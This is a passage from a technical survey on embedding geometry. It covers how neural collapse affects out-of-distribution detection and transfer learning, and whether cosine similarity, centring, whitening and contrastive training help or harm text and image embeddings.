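A system can also use features to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as a kind of animal absent from its training data, and decline to classify them. Collapse should help, because images of known classes gather near their class means and leave the space between the means empty. It would stop helping under complete test collapse, because unfamiliar images would also land on the class means.

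Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar images (correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (−0.60). They therefore designed a network that collapses in some layers but not others.

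Most of the network forms an encoder, whose features are for new classes. A penalty on the encoder discourages collapse:

−(1/N) Σ_n log (distance from feature n to its nearest neighbour in the batch),

with all features scaled to length 1. The penalty grows without limit as two features approach each other, so a class can't shrink to a point. After the encoder come two layers with fixed simplex weights, called the projector, and then the classification head. The projector's features are for detection.

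The table gives errors averaged over eight new datasets. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on frozen features. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Network | Features | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | encoder | 41.9% | 87.6% |
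| | projector | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary network | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | encoder | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | projector | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | ordinary network | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| | encoder | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | projector | 63.5% | 83.2% |

Using a different layer for each purpose worked better than the ordinary network on both measures, though the transformer's transfer error barely changed. Accuracy on the original classes fell by less than 1 point. Detection is still poor, since even the best system accepts 65% of unfamiliar images.

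The penalty may not be the reason transfer improved. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics of the whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately. When they put batch normalization back into the VGG17 and kept everything else the same, transfer error rose from 41.9% to 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's. The evidence for the fixed projector is clearer, because making it trainable raised detection error from 65.1% to 74.0%.

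Detection can also use whatever collapse an existing classifier has, without retraining. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) rescales each direction by its within-class variance, then measures the squared distance from an image's feature to every class mean. Earlier detectors used only the smallest of these distances, and *MahaVar* adds their variance across classes.

In a collapsed network with K classes, a familiar image has a squared distance of about 0 to its own class mean and the same value D to all the others. The variance of these K squared distances is D²(K − 1)/K², or 0.09D² for ten classes. For an unfamiliar image equally far from every mean, the variance is zero. The variance and the smallest distance complement each other as ways to detect unfamiliar images. If an unfamiliar image differs from the known classes in a direction perpendicular to all the differences between their means,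 every squared distance grows by the same amount, so the image can be detected by its smallest distance but the variance does not change.

Kim and Yoon report the best results among the methods they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The variance signal was weaker for vision transformers on ImageNet. They attribute this to ViT-B's 768 feature dimensions, which are too few for 1,000 class means to form a simplex frame.

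## Cosine similarity on text encoders and ways of repairing it

Software that compares texts usually ranks them by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Anisotropy in either sense could distort that ranking, and each sense requires a different repair.

### Nineteen encoders and nineteen metrics

Parupudi compared cosine with eighteen other ways of comparing two vectors, none of which has parameters to fit. The comparison covered nineteen encoders, from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters. Of the seven datasets, three contain human similarity ratings, two contain paraphrases, and two have labels for whether one sentence follows from another, so none tests retrieval. Parupudi scored each metric by the rank correlation between its values and the labels.

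Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the variance, and well spread otherwise.

| | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Score of cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative | +0.055 | +0.001 |
| Gain from rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Gain from Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Gain from Manhattan distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
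| Gain from the plain dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The rank metric replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks. Canberra distance divides the absolute difference in each coordinate by the sum of the two absolute values, then adds up the results. Both limit the influence of a single large coordinate. For example, let a = (50, 1, 2, 3), b = (20, 1, 2, 3) and c = (50, 3, 2, 1). Cosine similarity places a closer to c (0.998) than to b (0.994), although a and b agree on three of the four coordinates. The rank correlation is 1 for a and b but only 0.2 for a and c. Canberra distance also places a closer to b, but Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences without scaling them, places a closer to c.

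The variance share of the largest coordinate predicts the gain with a linear correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.86. Without GPT-2, an outlier, the linear correlation is 0.91. Average cosine predicts the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69, evidently because a large shared offset doesn't always spoil the ranking. The two E5-large encoders, for example, have average cosines of about 0.7, but no coordinate holds more than 0.2% of the variance, and the alternatives are useless for them.

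Overall concentration also doesn't determine how much other metrics improve on cosine similarity. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and RoBERTa have nearly the same IsoScore (0.028 and 0.029), but the best alternative gains 0.004 on SFR-Embedding-Mistral and 0.057 on RoBERTa. The largest coordinate holds 0.5% of the variance in the first and 8.4% in the second. This makes sense, because the metrics that beat cosine depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating all the embeddings would leave every cosine unchanged but could erase the rank metric's advantage.

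Most of the well-spread encoders were trained with a cosine-based loss, and most of the crowded ones are plain language models, but there are two exceptions. E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine loss but is crowded, and the alternatives to cosine help it. Multilingual BERT is a plain language model but counts as well spread, and the alternatives don't help it. Parupudi concludes that whether they help depends on an encoder's geometry, not its training. Two encoders are weak evidence for this, and the classification of multilingual BERT depends on where the threshold is set. Its IsoScore is almost the same as ordinary BERT's (0.068 and 0.064), and their largest coordinates, at 0.5% and 1.5%, lie just on either side of the threshold.

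Deleting the directions of greatest variance gives better evidence. In the crowded encoders, deleting the top one raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.364, and deleting the top ten raised it to 0.417. Deleting the top ten also cut the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 87%, while deleting ten random directions cut it by only 10%. In the well-spread encoders, deleting the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions carried useful information. The crowded encoders still scored far below the well-spread ones after the deletions, which suggests that a few high-variance directions don't cause most of the difference between the groups.

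### When training leaves the cosines undetermined

Cosine similarity can also fail for a reason unrelated to crowding. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. If we multiply one coordinate of every user vector by ten and divide the same coordinate of every item vector by ten, the predictions stay the same but the cosines between items change. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing their second coordinates by ten raises it to 0.98, while dividing their first coordinates by ten instead lowers it to −0.98.

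This is the same freedom that a classifier has between its features and its class vectors. Whether training removes it depends on the regularization. Let X be a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. The user vectors are the rows of XA and the item vectors are the rows of B. Steck and colleagues compare two training problems:

minimize ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

minimize ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

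The first objective penalizes only the product of the embedding matrices. In linear models, this penalty is equivalent to dropout on the inputs. The rescaling doesn't change the product, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

The other problem penalizes users and items separately, as ordinary weight decay on both factors would. Suppose that in one direction a user scale p and an item scale q must multiply to a total strength s. The penalty p² + q² is smallest when p = q, which fixes the scale. If the two penalties have different strengths, the best ratio of p to q changes by the same factor in every direction, so the cosines stay the same. Koromilas and colleagues point out that decay on the head alone does not fix the scale. The argument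 also doesn't cover AdamW, which applies its decay outside the loss.

Even when the solution is unique, its cosine similarities can depend on an arbitrary choice of weight decay strength, λ. In the solution of Steck and colleagues, a direction with singular value σ in the data gets an item scale of √(σ − λ), or zero if λ exceeds σ. Suppose two items have the same loading on a direction with σ = 10 and opposite loadings on one with σ = 2, all of equal size. Their cosine is 0.67 with almost no decay, 0.80 with λ = 1, and 1 with λ = 2. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution is the most useful one. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers often have different regularization, but their experiments cover only linear models on simulated data. A balanced, collapsed classifier with penalties on both features and head avoids this problem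 because all its K − 1 directions have equal strength, so the decay shrinks them equally and the angles of the simplex don't change.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, and that fixing every vector's length at 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale coordinates. Normalizing after training can't help, because cosine already ignores length. The proof has a gap, since some rescalings keep every length at 1 and still change the cosines. For example, multiplying the first coordinates of (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 by √1.9 and their second by √0.1 preserves both lengths but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.9. With many items in varied directions, no such rescaling preserves every length, so the conclusion holds for most real collections.

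### Evidence that anisotropy can be harmless

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is harmful, partly because they test different tasks. It can even help with sorting texts into groups. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that highly anisotropic embeddings produced good clusterings.

Mickus and Attieh argue that linear classification conflicts with isotropy, because a linear classifier works best when each label's vectors cluster together, and vectors clustered this way can't be isotropic. To test this, they adjusted sentence and word embeddings directly, without a network, to improve classification on four datasets, a setup close to the free-features model. Over 1,000 updates, the clusters became tighter and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

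Their general claim is too strong, because the 1,024 collapsed classes at the ends of 512 perpendicular axes form perfect clusters and still have an IsoScore of 1. The conflict arises when there are few labels and many dimensions, as in their sentiment task, with two labels in 384 dimensions.

The geometry of some encoders' embeddings depends on the task instruction. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave encoders the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions. The embeddings from gte-Qwen2 were more concentrated with classification instructions, with an IsoScore of 0.005, than with search query instructions, with an IsoScore of 0.078. Using only the first 2 of its 3,584 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.3 on classification tasks, slightly above the 75.7 that E5-large reached with all 1,024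 of its own. Retrieval required more coordinates. Keeping 512 lowered gte-Qwen2's retrieval score by about 1.5 points, and keeping fewer lowered it further.

There is fairly good evidence that an offset does not harm ranking. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports average cosines of about 0.2 for all-mpnet, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.8 for e5-large on the same sentences, and notes that the three models perform comparably in practice.

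Gao and colleagues propose that concentration hurts retrieval only when it comes from mixing different meanings in one text. If k sentence vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of c, their mean has an average cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k) with them. For ten sentences this is 0.80 when c = 0.6, but only 0.44 when c = 0.1, so the embedding of a varied text represents each of its sentences poorly.

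In one experiment, researchers lengthened every sentence in a corpus, by repeating it or adding other sentences, and checked whether 1,000 queries still found the same nearest neighbours. Repetition raised the average cosine a little and almost always preserved the nearest neighbour. Adding other sentences raised it more and preserved the nearest neighbour for at most about 70% of queries. However, a sentence with nine unrelated ones attached is a different text, and even a perfect encoder might rank it differently. The result therefore shows the harm from mixing topics more clearly than the harm from anisotropy.

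Geometry is also a poor guide to how well a language model predicts text. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small models of varying size, data and training settings (*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, 2026). The best models often had class vectors of high effective rank, but models with nearly the same loss could differ twofold in effective rank. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank substantially but had no consistent effect on performance. Average cosine and the isotropy score of Mu and Viswanath did not predict performance reliably either. Models with very low rank did lose more accuracy when the researchers compressed their weights to fewer bits.

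Isotropy has its best record on tasks that rank items by degree of similarity. Mickus and Attieh cite reports that it helps with word and sentence similarity, matching across languages, and text retrieval. They suggest that tight clusters hurt such tasks because similarity changes abruptly at the edge of a cluster.

### Centring, removing directions and whitening

Three repairs work on stored embeddings without retraining the encoder. Let μ be the mean of a large sample of embeddings, and let u_1, u_2, … be the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, in order of decreasing variance λ_1, λ_2, …. Each embedding x then becomes

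- x − μ (centring)
- x − μ − Σ_{i ≤ r} (u_i · (x − μ)) u_i (centring and removing the top r directions)
- Σ_i λ_i^(−1/2) (u_i · (x − μ)) u_i (whitening).

Centring, which removes the shared offset, matters most when a program compares cosines with a fixed threshold. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) describes a test that labels sentence pairs by whether their cosine exceeds 0.5. GPT-2's average cosine is 0.996, so almost every pair would exceed that threshold.

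Removing the top directions targets variance concentration. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) object in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that this discards information and that the right number of directions to remove differs between models. They prefer whitening, which keeps every direction but gives each a variance of 1. Versions of whitening differ only by a rotation, so they produce the same cosines. ZCA, the version above, moves the vectors as little as possible.

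Ono and colleagues applied whitening to a test that measures social bias by comparing cosines, for example between names and pleasant or unpleasant words. In GPT-2 the average cosine fell from 0.997 to nearly zero, but centring alone would explain that drop, so it is weak evidence about whitening itself. The test results changed more strikingly, with over 30% of the 70 gaining or losing statistical significance. Whitened embeddings of the most anisotropic models also matched human similarity ratings better, which is some reason to trust the new results over the old ones.

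Whitening became popular because of gains like these on similarity ratings. *WhiteningBERT* also reports such gains, averaged across several language models. The gains don't carry over to other tasks. *Just Rank* (2022) found that whitening and removing the top directions greatly improved results on similarity ratings, but had little effect on other tasks or made results somewhat worse.

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested whitening on eight encoders across seven classification datasets. It lowered the average accuracy of all eight. BERT, with 768 dimensions, fell from 79.5% to 76.3%, and LLaMA, with 4,096, fell from 81.5% to 66.2%. On similarity ratings, whitening improved BERT and LLaMA but not the encoders already fine-tuned for comparing sentences.

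Whitening is reversible when the covariance has full rank, so a linear head on whitened vectors can compute the same scores as before. The losses in classification must therefore come from fitting the head to limited data, or from estimating the covariance with too few texts. If a sample has no more texts than dimensions, whitening generally turns it into a simplex frame with one vector per *text*, so that every text is equally far from every other. One dataset has 3,777 customer reviews, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions, and accuracy on it fell from 90.4% to 60.8% after whitening. We would expect roughly this result if Forooghi and colleagues estimated the covariance from those reviews alone.

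### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes the encoder itself. For a text with embedding u and a matching text with embedding v, a common loss, which You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, sets out, is

−log [ exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σ_i exp(cos(u, v_i)/τ) ],

where the v_i are the embeddings of v and of other texts in the batch, and τ is the temperature. You describes the loss as two goals on a sphere, to bring matching pairs together and to spread all the embeddings apart. It is the cross-entropy of a normalized head in which other texts take the place of class vectors. In effect, every matching pair is its own class, so there are far more classes than dimensions. In the symmetric model of Lu and Steinerberger, that is the case in which the best arrangement approaches a uniform sphere, with no offset and no dominant direction.

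In practice, contrastive training makes text encoders only partly isotropic. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured an IsoScore of 0.019 for BERT's summary vector and 0.161 for a version of BERT after contrastive training. Averaging BERT's token vectors already gave 0.097, so the choice of vector accounts for some of the difference. Parupudi measured a smaller change between Mistral-7B and E5-Mistral, which was trained from it. The IsoScore rose from 0.004 to 0.008, and the share of the largest coordinate fell from 3.2% to 2.6%.

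Contrastive training can also leave a large offset, as in E5-large. A low temperature is one possible reason. An offset that raises the average cosine to 0.7 shrinks the differences between cosines to about 30% of their original size. A difference of 1 between the matching text and another text becomes 0.3, but at a temperature of 0.01 the softmax still gives the matching text e³⁰ times as much weight. The loss is then close to zero with or without the offset, so training does little to remove it.

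### The same repairs on a collapsed classifier

Repairs that help a language model with crowded embeddings can ruin the embeddings of a collapsed classifier. The following example is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose that ten classes have collapsed in 512 dimensions. Their centred means have length r and form a simplex frame, which uses nine directions. The other 503 directions contain noise that is independent between directions and between images, with a total variance equal to 1% of the variance between classes.

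Centring is safe, because it removes any shared offset without changing the distances between images.

Removing the top directions erases the differences between classes. The nine class directions all have the same variance, so which one ranks first is arbitrary. If the top direction is the line between two class means, removing it merges those two classes completely. Removing ten directions, the number that helped the crowded encoders most, deletes all nine class directions and leaves only noise.

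Full whitening is nearly as destructive:

1. Each class direction has a variance of r²/9. Whitening scales this to 1, so the squared length of a class mean becomes 9.
2. Each noise direction also gets a variance of 1, however faint the noise was, so the squared length of an image's noise becomes about 503.
3. Two images of the same class now have an average cosine of 9/512 ≈ 0.018. For different classes it is −1/512 ≈ −0.002.
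4. The dot product of two noise vectors has a standard deviation of √503, so individual cosines vary by about √503/512 ≈ 0.044.

Same-class cosines have fallen from almost 1 to less than half the noise. An image of the query's class would outrank an image of another class only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In general, the average same-class cosine after whitening is (K − 1)/d, so the damage depends on the number of classes per dimension. The table repeats the calculation for the class counts and dimensions of three image classifiers from the section on balanced training, again assuming complete collapse apart from the noise.

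| Classes K | Dimensions d | Same-class cosine | Noise in each cosine | Same class ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 62% |
| 100 | 2,048 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 0.488 | 0.016 | almost 100% |

Whitening only the K − 1 class directions and dropping the rest would avoid the problem, since those directions already have equal variance and the simplex would keep its shape. But in a real network, the remaining directions can hold differences that the labels don't name as well as noise. In the coarse-label experiment of Yang and colleagues, the difference between airplanes and dogs is one example. Dropping these directions would remove such differences and complete the collapse that training left unfinished.

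Contrastive training would counteract the collapse. If each image's only match is an altered copy of itself, the loss pushes apart images of the same class, which restores some of the scatter that long classification training removed. This requires the original images and further training, so it can't repair stored embeddings if nothing else was kept.
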